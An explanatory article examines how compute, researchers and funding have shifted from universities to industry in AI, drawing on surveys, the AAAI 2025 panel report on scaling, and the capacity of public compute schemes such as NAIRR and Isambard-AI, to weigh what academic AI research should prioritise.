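# What should academic AI research prioritize when frontier models need industry-scale compute?

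## How far have compute, researchers and money moved from universities to industry?

Until the early 2010s, university researchers built most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but companies now build nearly all of them. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, needs more computing power (compute) than any university can buy.

Academics disagree about how to respond. Some want universities to seek more compute, above all through shared, publicly funded machines such as the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Others would have them leave large-scale work to companies and focus on theory or neglected approaches. A 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, considered whether they should. Universities could also test the companies' models, study what happens inside them and make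 them safer. These options draw on the same staff and grants, and the case for each depends on how wide the gap with industry is and what causes it.

### What it takes to train a frontier model

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a computer feeds the model text, has it predict the next word or word fragment (a token), measures the error and nudges the parameters to reduce it. Each token costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter, so for a standard network engineers estimate the total as

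C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A larger model also needs more data to make good use of its size. Ten times the parameters with ten times the data costs a hundred times the compute. Researchers call this route to better models, with more compute, more data and larger networks, scaling.

Training a frontier model requires paying for engineers as well as computation. The model does not fit in the memory of one GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training, so engineers split the work across a cluster of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Someone also has to step in when hardware fails. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that individuals or small teams do most doctoral research, and that universities rarely employ dedicated staff for such clusters.

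Leading models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, in some cases for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The most compute-intensive runs with known power use, including the one for xAI's Grok 3, drew more than 100 megawatts. Besiroglu and colleagues put the cost of training widely used models at tens of millions of dollars, and compute per model has kept growing since. In a survey cited by Allen and Taufer (2026) in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, a US computer science department at the 90th percentile spent \$45.5 million in a year on all of its research, an amount that a single training run could use up.

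### How the divide opened

Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them (91.6%), universities alone produced one, and joint teams produced five. The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, which picks models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for high citation rates. It is not exhaustive, and it favours organisations that can afford to build record-setting models. Academia still produced 68.1% of the world's AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5% for industry.

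*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) was the first systematic attempt to explain the shift, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) suddenly and unexpectedly took over AI research. Other branches of computer science were little affected, so Ahmed and Wahed used non-AI conferences to estimate how many papers each group of institutions would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. They measured deep learning's effect as the difference between the actual count and this estimate, a technique known as generalized synthetic control.

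Large technology firms published 44 more papers per AI conference per year than the estimate, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. So the early divide was between top-ranked and lower-ranked universities as well as between academia and industry.

This is decent evidence that the rise of deep learning changed who publishes, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason, because deep learning also made private datasets and trained people more valuable, and firms had an advantage in both. For compute in particular, Ahmed and Wahed rely on an analysis of the papers' wording, which finds that large firms focus more on deep-learning topics than universities do.

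Ahmed and Wahed then tracked industry's share over time with Neil Thompson of MIT. Their 2023 article in *Science*, *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, is descriptive and does not use a counterfactual. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to a summary on the website of UAEH, a Mexican university. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company co-author rose much less, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

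Besiroglu and colleagues defined large models more broadly, as the top quarter by compute among their contemporaries in a dataset of some 650 notable models. They also excluded models that qualified only because they were widely deployed, since that criterion favours companies. The academic share of large models still fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. ProtT5-XXL, a protein model, was the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) from an academically led team. It used a national laboratory's supercomputers, but still took less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest. The gap was smaller in ordinary research. In papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams, though some company teams used similar equipment to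 academics.

### What an academic laboratory can train

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers, mostly PhD students, at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the computing power available to them. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more access could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 41% could not link several machines for one job. Access varied widely. One respondent's college had four gaming-grade GPUs in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent was expecting a national pool that turned out to have 10,000 top-end chips.

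Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long such equipment would take to reproduce known models. They searched for the fastest settings on each machine, timed a few training steps and extrapolated to the full run. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on the same amount of text.

| Pythia model (parameters) | Days on 4 RTX 3090s (desktop GPUs) | Days on 4 A100s (data-centre GPUs) | Days on 8 H100s (newer data-centre GPUs) |
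|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |

The table's encouraging result is for the billion-parameter model. Pythia's developers trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100s can do it in 72 GPU-days with careful tuning and 164 without, so a good part of what looks like a hardware shortage is a lack of tuning expertise. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that academics can do more pretraining than is commonly assumed, which is right for models of this size. But the estimates omit some of the overhead of a real run, and a controlled experiment needs at least two runs. Grok 4, which Stanford HAI puts at 3 trillion parameters, is more than 400 times the size of the largest model in the table.

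Fifty volunteers recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack are a limited sample, but later and larger studies point the same way. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined thousands of conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs. Published GPU counts tend to be too low. Where the researchers could compare survey answers with the papers, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than their paper stated, and 15% reported using fewer.

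Hardware has improved since then, mostly through newer chips. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from the main conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Among papers with usable figures, the median set-up became nearly 14 times as powerful between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2025 papers that stated a GPU count, only about one in nine used nine or more GPUs.

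### A shortage, or a different choice of questions?

Chen and colleagues also asked whether more hardware brings more influence. Within each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported hardware capability but received only 27% to 32% of citations. After adjusting for topic, year and other traits, they found that papers with ten times the hardware ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. Adding hardware to their statistical model increased the share of variation it explained by less than half a percentage point. Hao and colleagues likewise found only a modest link between GPU count and citations, but a stronger link between the chips' total speed and citations.

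These datasets include only researchers who had enough compute to finish and publish a paper, so they do not show that compute hardly matters. Ideas that researchers dropped for lack of GPUs do not appear in them. The measure of compute is also rough, because only 38.5% of the papers that Chen and colleagues collected gave both the type and the number of GPUs, and those details do not show how long the hardware ran.

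Model counts have the opposite weakness, because one notable academic model in a year could mean either that universities cannot build such models or that few academics want to. Besiroglu and colleagues allow for both explanations. The causes they list for the divide include money, engineering skill and access to clusters, but also academics' wider range of interests, since a small gain from a well-explored method is worth more to a company than to a scientist looking for something new. They found that academic-only teams lose ground in topics where compute-related words become more common, which fits either explanation.

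Researchers' own accounts suggest that at least some of them are short of compute. Two thirds of respondents to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey rated their computing clusters at three out of five or lower, and most wanted to run more expensive experiments. People who feel short of compute are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share is uncertain. Ahmed told the *Financial Times* that many researchers had abandoned lines of work because they lacked "the compute or the engineering talent", according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*. A clean test would allocate compute by lottery and track what the winners chose to study, but none of these researchers had comparable data.

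Limited compute seems to constrain academics most in pretraining. It was the only stage for which Hao and colleagues found significantly higher GPU use, and 13.3% of the papers dealt with it. Most of the others adapted existing models or studied them in use, most often Meta's Llama family, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Many academics have already adjusted by building on what companies release, but this leaves them dependent on what companies decide to release. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

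### Departing professors and new PhDs

AI researchers have also moved to industry. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs took company jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and companies' hiring of AI faculty has risen eightfold since 2006, according to figures from the *Science* article reproduced on Slashdot. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites work by Jurowetzki and colleagues that also finds a growing number of researchers switching from universities to companies. These sources report trends without estimating what would have happened otherwise, so they don't establish whether universities would have had posts for these researchers or what research was lost.

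Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, come closer to measuring harm. They found that after AI professors left universities between 2004 and 2018, students at those universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. An earlier version of their work, which Ahmed and Wahed cite, counted 180 AI professors whom large firms had hired from North American universities.

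Gofman and Jin considered whether professors were leaving places already in decline, where students would have done worse anyway. They looked for hidden shocks to the university or its city and judge them an unlikely explanation. The effect is significant for departures of tenured professors, professors at top universities and deep learning specialists, which supports their case because students would lose scarce knowledge when these people leave. The evidence is observational, however, and the outcome measured is start-ups, so it doesn't show whether the remaining researchers did worse science.

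### Company money and joint research

Universities' research spending has grown, but the gap with industry has widened because industry's spending grew much faster. Allen and Taufer report that median research spending at US computing departments that grant PhDs rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold *every year* over roughly the same period, driven by cloud companies' data centres.

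Public money has also become harder to win. The US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, and applicants' success rate fell from 26% to 19%. In the latest year, spending grew mainly in the best-funded departments and almost not at all in the bottom quarter.

That makes company funding attractive, but such funding could compromise researchers' independence. Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder for only 998 foundation-model papers, or 15.3% of the total. Of those 998, 29.3% had corporate support and 85.5% had government support, with some receiving both. The corporate share across all the papers could be well above or below 29.3%. These figures also don't show whether the money changed what the researchers asked or concluded. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that critics should work independently of the companies, and cite press reports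 that Google dismissed an employee after she co-authored a paper on the risks of large language models. A tenured professor with a company grant has more protection than an employee, but how much more is unclear.

Defenders of close ties reply that joint work brings universities data, hardware and readers. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, using AI conference papers published up to 2020. Teams that mixed academics and company researchers wrote the most-cited papers. Much of their citation advantage came from being larger and more senior. It shrank by about 40% when Liang and colleagues adjusted for team size, seniority, year and field.

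Liang and colleagues scored each paper's novelty by how unusual its combination of references was, and in 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median industry paper. Teams that mixed academic and company researchers scored between the two. Their papers drew more citations when company researchers were first and last authors, the positions that usually mark a paper's leaders, and were more novel when academics led. Unusual references are a crude measure of novelty, and the data end before ChatGPT's release. But Houssard, who compared how teams handle papers and code, also found that mixed teams are closer to industry in how they work and which questions they choose. A university that joins a company project for its compute may well gain citations, but it would probably lose some of its say over the research question.

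## What did the AAAI panel find, and does it favour research beyond scaling?

The case for leaving large-scale training to companies would be stronger if scaling were also unlikely to achieve the field's larger goals. Supporters of that view often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). About three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

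### The panel and its chapters

Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, then AAAI's president, recruited 24 experienced researchers, who worked with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025. AAAI (2025) published their report that March, in non-technical language for policymakers, funders and the press. AIhub (2025) lists its 17 chapters, which range from reasoning and hardware to geopolitics and include one each on AGI, the diversity of research approaches and the role of academia. Panel members later discussed AGI again in a video recorded for AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison, said in Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) that the report was unfinished and that more chapters would follow.

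Most panel members work at universities, and a few listed posts at IBM, Microsoft or Sony. Google staff contributed to the chapters on hardware and AGI, but no panel member listed a post at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. So the panel had long experience of AI's earlier booms and busts but little inside knowledge of what the largest training runs were achieving.

In several chapters, the panel argues for work that scaling alone would not supply. Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, who chaired the chapter on reasoning, separate plausible reasoning from formal reasoning. A language model's argument may be convincing and still be wrong, whereas a sound formal procedure guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises. They want research that combines the two, for instance by joining neural networks to symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit facts and rules.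 In the chapter on embodied AI, Alan Mackworth argues that a system that only reads text or watches video cannot learn how to act in the world. But Mackworth also praises work that uses language models to plan a robot's actions, and neither chapter includes a recommendation to abandon large models.

Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the ethics and safety chapter, come closest to addressing the choice universities face about compute. They think academia has a natural role in ethics and safety research because it owes no duty to shareholders, but they note that the leading models are too large and costly for academics to develop. They leave three research questions open: whether academics therefore need much larger compute budgets, whether partnerships with companies would create too great a conflict of interest, and whether scale might start to matter less. About 58% of respondents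 to the ethics questions were concerned that the field lacked resources, but those resources could be staff and grants as much as GPUs.

### How many people doubted scaling?

The survey drew 475 respondents, 67% of them affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. In the AGI results, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In a post about the report, van der Weij highlighted that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

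Respondents chose which themes to answer, and many skipped most of them, although TechSpot reported the 76% as the view of all 475 people. Slightly over 55% answered the reasoning questions, 36% those on public perceptions of AI, and 31% those on embodied AI. For the theme on AI agents, AAAI gave percentages to two decimal places, such as 68.86% and 54.49%, which fit a total of 167 people. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, that would be about 150 to 260 people, and the 76% would represent roughly 110 to 200 researchers.

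A random sample of 150 would still give a clear result, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A bigger problem than the sample's size is that it was not random, as Rodney Brooks warns in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the AAAI chapter he chaired, and as Mackworth's chapter also cautions. People who care about a theme are more likely to answer questions on it, and AAAI's community includes many who have spent careers on alternatives to neural networks. Among those who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reached human-level reasoning. They may be right, but they have a professional stake in the answer. Company leaders have the opposite stake, because their predictions that AGI is close help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy, as Fortune (2025) pointed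 out.

The survey's wording is also ambiguous. "Current AI approaches" might mean pretraining on ever more text, or it might include the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that companies now add afterwards. A respondent could also doubt that scaling will reach AGI and still expect it to outperform every academic alternative for the next decade. The answers date from the winter of 2024–25 or earlier, before much of the recent progress. The survey is decent evidence that many academics outside the leading companies wanted a wider range of research, but poor evidence about which research would work.

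Larger surveys have also had problems with self-selection. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 randomly chosen people who had published AI papers to take part in 2024. About one in twenty completed the questionnaire, and 4,260 responses were analysed. Asked what worried them most about AI, 5.1% named hype and 3.9% named the concentration of power in a few companies. In AAAI's much smaller group, 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research. The questions are too different to compare directly, but researchers seem more willing to agree that hype is a problem than to name it as their main concern.

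### From "unlikely" to "dead end"

The headlines went further than the survey. Gizmodo said the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed "current AI approaches" to language models. Frank Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, in Futurism, said the money was going "Into a Dead End". Futurism's claim does not follow from the 76%, because a method can fall short of AGI and still be worth the investment.

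Landymore's article opens with a quotation from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, who told *New Scientist* that the vast investments in scaling were "misplaced". Russell's full objection was to scaling without any comparable effort to understand what was going on inside the models. Universities could respond by studying large models as well as by looking for replacements.

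*Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) similarly disputes the idea that only scaling remains to be done in AI. It comes from a task force of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which brings US computing researchers together to set out research directions. The task force began with discussions among AAAI Fellows in February and March 2025, so its conclusions do not independently support the AAAI panel's.

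### What the sceptics advise

In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, advised students who hoped to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models, because large companies were already handling that work and students could add little. In early 2025, when he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he told AFP that making language models larger would not be enough to match human intelligence, as Fortune reported. LeCun argues that text holds too little of what people know about the physical world, and estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models take in from text. He wants systems to learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. The architecture he favours predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and skips unpredictable detail, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

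LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds world models. It raised about \$1 billion in March 2026. He has kept his chair at New York University, but his decision to do the main work at a company suggests that research beyond language models may not be cheap. Learning from video also takes a great deal of compute. If world models succeed, universities may face the same compute gap with industry in a new field, after a head start of a few years at best.

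Togelius, also at New York University, and Yannakakis, at the University of Malta, start from the academic's position rather than a theory of intelligence. In *Choose Your Weapon* (2023), a half-joking guide for "depressed" AI academics, they accept that scaling works and ask what a professor with a few students and a few dozen GPUs can still do. They don't rank their strategies, and they acknowledge the faults of each.

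Competing directly with industry is the least promising option. A single experiment that trained an agent to craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft used 720 GPUs for nine days, or 6,480 GPU-days. A laboratory with four of the same GPUs would need more than four years. Most experiments fail at first, so a single large grant for cloud computing would not be enough either. Doctoral students also need papers of their own within a few years to advance their careers, but a large project requires many people to work on one system, and only one of them can be first author.

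Researchers can instead work on smaller problems. A toy task, such as navigation in a simple grid, can show that a new method has an advantage, and others can test it on something larger. But this work gets less attention and perhaps less funding, and some subjects, especially language, are hard to shrink beyond a certain point. Small models that run on phones or in cars have practical uses and are easier to understand, but they are limited in what they can do. Reinforcement learning doesn't need huge datasets, but it still needs long and repeated runs. Adapting a model that a company has released avoids the cost of pretraining, but works badly when the new domain is far from the original training data.

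Togelius and Yannakakis have mostly chosen subjects that companies neglect. They helped to build a research community around automatically generating video-game levels when hardly anyone cared about it, and the technique later became useful for training reinforcement-learning systems to cope with unfamiliar situations. Papers on such subjects have trouble getting into the most influential conferences, and the subjects may never attract much interest. A bolder strategy is to try methods that, according to theory, should not work, a category that once included neural networks. Academics can also take on projects that would embarrass a company. Togelius helped to build a writing assistant that nudged every user towards the style of Chuck Tingle, an author of absurd erotica, to question what such tools treat as neutral English.

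Founding a company or working with one brings data and compute, but investors want products within about two years, and partners may forbid publication. Togelius and Yannakakis argue that universities would have to stop making grants a condition of hiring and promotion, and start rewarding attempts that fail, before junior staff could pursue the riskier strategies. This seems to be their most important proposal. Both had tenure when they wrote, as they acknowledge. Both had also become known for work in a niche that happened to grow, and their account leaves out professors whose niches didn't.

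### Do small experiments carry over to large models?

Much of this advice assumes that an idea tested on a few GPUs will also work at the frontier. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about that. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. Barnett found that about half could have come from developers limited to eight H100 GPUs. That is more than the four GPUs of a typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, but within reach of better-equipped laboratories. Among the innovations that took substantial resources, however, the amount needed doubled every year.

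Earlier work estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured how much key innovations contributed by removing them one at a time from small models. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the remaining gain came from the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with compute.

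A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose that, with compute C, the avoidable part of a model's error is

old method: a × C^(−α)

new method: b × C^(−β)

where a and b are constants and β is larger than α, so the new method's error falls faster. Set the two errors equal and solve for the compute that each method needs. The new method's saving then grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β), where C is the old method's compute. With invented values of 0.04 for α and 0.05 for β, the exponent is 0.2. A method that saves nothing in a small test would, at a million times the compute, do the same job for about one sixteenth of the cost. If α and β are equal, the saving is the same at every size and a small test is enough.

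So Barnett's low-compute innovations may be numerous and still contribute a minority of the progress. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that many of the other innovations they tested depended little on scale, so small experiments can be trustworthy for a large class of ideas. The transformer also took little compute to demonstrate. In 2017, the Google team that introduced it trained its larger model in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. A well-equipped university group could have done that run, but it could not have discovered how valuable the design would be several years later at a scale many orders of magnitude larger.

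It makes sense for academics to test a new method at several model sizes and compare how fast the error falls as models grow, since a single small comparison doesn't measure that rate. Khandelwal and colleagues' timings suggest that this is feasible for models of up to about a billion parameters. Extrapolating from those results to a frontier model is still risky, and someone with a large cluster has to take that risk.

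Recent figures from OpenAI suggest that new ideas are again contributing a great deal. In November 2026 the company published a record of its base models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

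More compute is unlikely to explain most of this acceleration. As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about as much as the previous one, or slightly less. If compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, Stanford HAI's figure for the world's AI capacity, it would have to grow about 4,000-fold a year to produce a sevenfold acceleration by itself. Better algorithms or better training data must therefore account for much of the change, although a test on one company's code may exaggerate the general improvement. This partly supports the AAAI panel's preference for new approaches. But the ideas seem to have come from a company with enormous compute to test them with, and they have improved pretraining, which LeCun advised students to leave alone.

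### Is theory still a refuge?

Theorists need little beyond time and colleagues, so theory looks like the safest choice for a university without GPUs. There is also some sign that it is being neglected. When AAAI asked how the gap between the perception and the reality of AI was hindering research, 12% of those who answered said that theoretical work was suffering. More may share that worry, because each person apparently picked only one answer, and 74% picked the effect of hype on research directions.

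Theory no longer depends only on people, though. In October 2026, Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Theorists had assumed that no method could do essentially better than n² steps for the first and n³ for the second, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems have no faster solution either. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, this saves only about 1% of the steps, but any reduction in the exponents disproves the assumptions and invalidates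 the arguments that rely on them.

An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. This also makes one of the AAAI panel's contrasts outdated. There is still no guarantee that a language model's reasoning is sound, but that matters less in mathematics, where others can check the finished proof.

Theorists still have work to do. Two academics turned the model's proof into a simpler and stronger result, and somebody has to work out which of the arguments that relied on the old assumptions can be rescued. A model that can settle a precisely stated conjecture also may not be able to explain *why* large networks learn as they do. But a department that moves into theory to avoid competing with companies will compete with them there too. Its theorists may need few GPUs of their own, but they will increasingly want access to models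 as strong as the one that produced this proof, and Anthropic had not released that model.

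## Can shared public compute bring universities to the frontier?

Governments could buy compute and share it among universities that can't each buy enough. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) uses the term "public compute" loosely to mean government-funded schemes that provide compute to particular groups. NAIRR, the main American scheme, has helped hundreds of research teams, but on a much smaller scale than its planners wanted.

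### The plan for NAIRR and what came of it

Stanford HAI campaigned with 22 universities for a national research cloud in 2020. It makes its fullest case in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), which argues that academics invented nearly all of AI's core technologies, often by pursuing ideas with no immediate market, and that they train the people whom companies later hire. If no university can build a frontier system, students can't learn how to build one, and fewer people outside the companies can study whether such systems are safe. HAI therefore wants governments to keep investing. Stanford would benefit, but the point about training applies to any university.

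Compute alone wouldn't be enough. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by Stanford HAI's directors, also calls for software engineers, whom universities usually lack, and for "team science", in which research centres at several universities share staff, data and machines.

In January 2023, a task force of 12 experts from government, universities and private organisations delivered the plan Congress had ordered for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at \$2.6 billion over six years. Of that, \$2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources, with \$750 million of new investment every two years because hardware ages quickly. At least one machine would be able to train models with a trillion parameters. A separate operating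 body would need \$55 million to \$65 million a year.

The CREATE AI Act, a bill to carry out the plan, did not pass in the Congress that first considered it. The National Science Foundation (NSF) instead launched a pilot in January 2024, using existing public machines and contributions from companies. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center for \$35 million over five years.

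That money will not buy GPUs for researchers. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals, rules out acquiring or operating the hardware that supports researchers' projects, and allows only ancillary equipment. The centre will build a web portal, coordinate suppliers and support users. The Task Force also wanted other organisations to supply most of the hardware, so the fair comparison is with the operating budget it proposed. The centre will get \$7 million a year, about an eighth of the Task Force's lowest figure for that budget.

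NSF pays for some machines through other programmes, and Bruch quotes the Texas centre's director, Dan Stanzione, as expecting a new NSF-funded facility there to serve NAIRR users. But the newest programme for widening access, *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), again leaves hardware to others. It offers about \$100 million, typically \$4 million to \$12 million per hub over five years, for coordination, technical staff and teaching, while universities, states, companies and philanthropists must fund all the compute. The staff could be very useful, for the reasons HAI's directors give. However, applicants must show that they have or are acquiring the necessary resources, which favours regions that already have money.

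### What an equal share would buy

Isambard-AI in Bristol shows what a government can offer when it does buy hardware. It has 5,448 GPUs, according to the British government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. If all of them ran all year, they would supply

5,448 GPUs × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours

If that compute were divided equally among 900 projects, about as many teams as NAIRR has reached, each would get about 53,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to six GPUs running all year. Maintenance and gaps between jobs would reduce this somewhat. It would still be a big improvement for the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, who could use four GPUs for days at a time.

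Meta reported using 30.84 million GPU-hours, on chips of the same generation, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. That is about 580 of these shares, or nearly eight months of the whole machine. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company known for efficient training, took 2.8 million GPU-hours, excluding earlier experiments. A British team would need the whole machine for three weeks to do the same, leaving no computing time for the other 899 projects.

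NAIRR has less compute to share. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a set of slides by Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), lists five publicly funded systems with a total of 1,360 GPUs of this generation, a quarter of Isambard-AI's number. Split equally among the pilot's 900 teams, a year on these systems would give each team about 13,000 GPU-hours, or one and a half GPUs for the year. This is only a rough guide to what teams received. They could have received more, because the pilot also has older chips and company contributions and the teams did not all work at once, or less, because some of the machines also serve other researchers.

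Equal shares would suit few projects anyway. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes ten users from Isambard-AI's first year. A Manchester team retrained a weather model to map air pollution in two days on eight GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours. Another group used 50,000 GPU-hours, about an equal share, to build more than 600 financial forecasting models. A team at University College London has used over half a million GPU-hours on language models for Welsh, Irish and other British languages.

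In the largest project in the list, Prima Mente, a company working on dementia, received a million GPU-hours and trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token puts the training at 4.8 × 10^25 operations. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a paper on the machine's design, gives its peak speed as 21 × 10^18 low-precision operations a second. Even at that speed, a million GPU-hours would supply less than a third of the operations needed. The company may have also used other machines, or a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Either way, the project does not show that a million GPU-hours are enough to train an ordinary model of this size.

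Those who allocate public compute therefore have to choose between many small projects and a few large ones. Britain's 2026 *AI open access call* had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours and accepted requests for 50,000 to 1.4 million, so it could support 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. The University of Bristol reports that every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Researchers will ask for more compute when it is free, so oversubscription is little evidence of how much the extra compute would achieve, but it does show that allocators still have to set priorities even with a large machine.

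### Who supplies the public's compute?

Some critics thought NAIRR would strengthen the companies it was supposed to balance. AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organisations concerned with technology and power, made this case to the Task Force. They argued that modern AI depends on computing power and data that a handful of companies control, and that NAIRR would have to license machines from those companies because nobody else could provide large enough ones in the near future. Public money would then pay for the companies' expansion, researchers would learn to use their tools, and regulators would find it harder to restrain them. The two organisations wanted the money to go instead to scholarships and neglected research, including work in law, history and anthropology that needs no GPUs.

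John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford HAI who supported NAIRR, told *Science* that a public supercomputer centre "would be obsolete within a few years" and that innovation happened in commercial clouds. In a later essay, the AI Now Institute wrote that NAIRR's planners recognised the concentration of power in AI but proposed no structural remedy for it.

Publicly owned machines are the obvious reply. The University of Bristol was operating one within four years of the critics saying they saw no way for institutions truly separate from the large technology companies to create and maintain such computers soon. Etchemendy reasonably worried that the machines would become obsolete. The Task Force's answer was to propose new investment every two years, though nobody has funded that cycle on the scale it proposed.

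NAIRR's current list of suppliers only partly supports the critics. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed Microsoft Azure, IBM and Voltage Park as active cloud providers, and Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service as "on pause". Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) had already listed those three as paused. Most of the cloud companies' support came as donations. NSF announced a million GPU-hours from Voltage Park, about as much as NAIRR's five newest public systems can supply in a month. Microsoft pledged \$20 million in credits, according to NSF. At an assumed \$4 per GPU-hour, these would buy 5 million GPU-hours, or about five months of the same systems' time. These one-off donations are useful, but the public machines keep running after the credits are spent.

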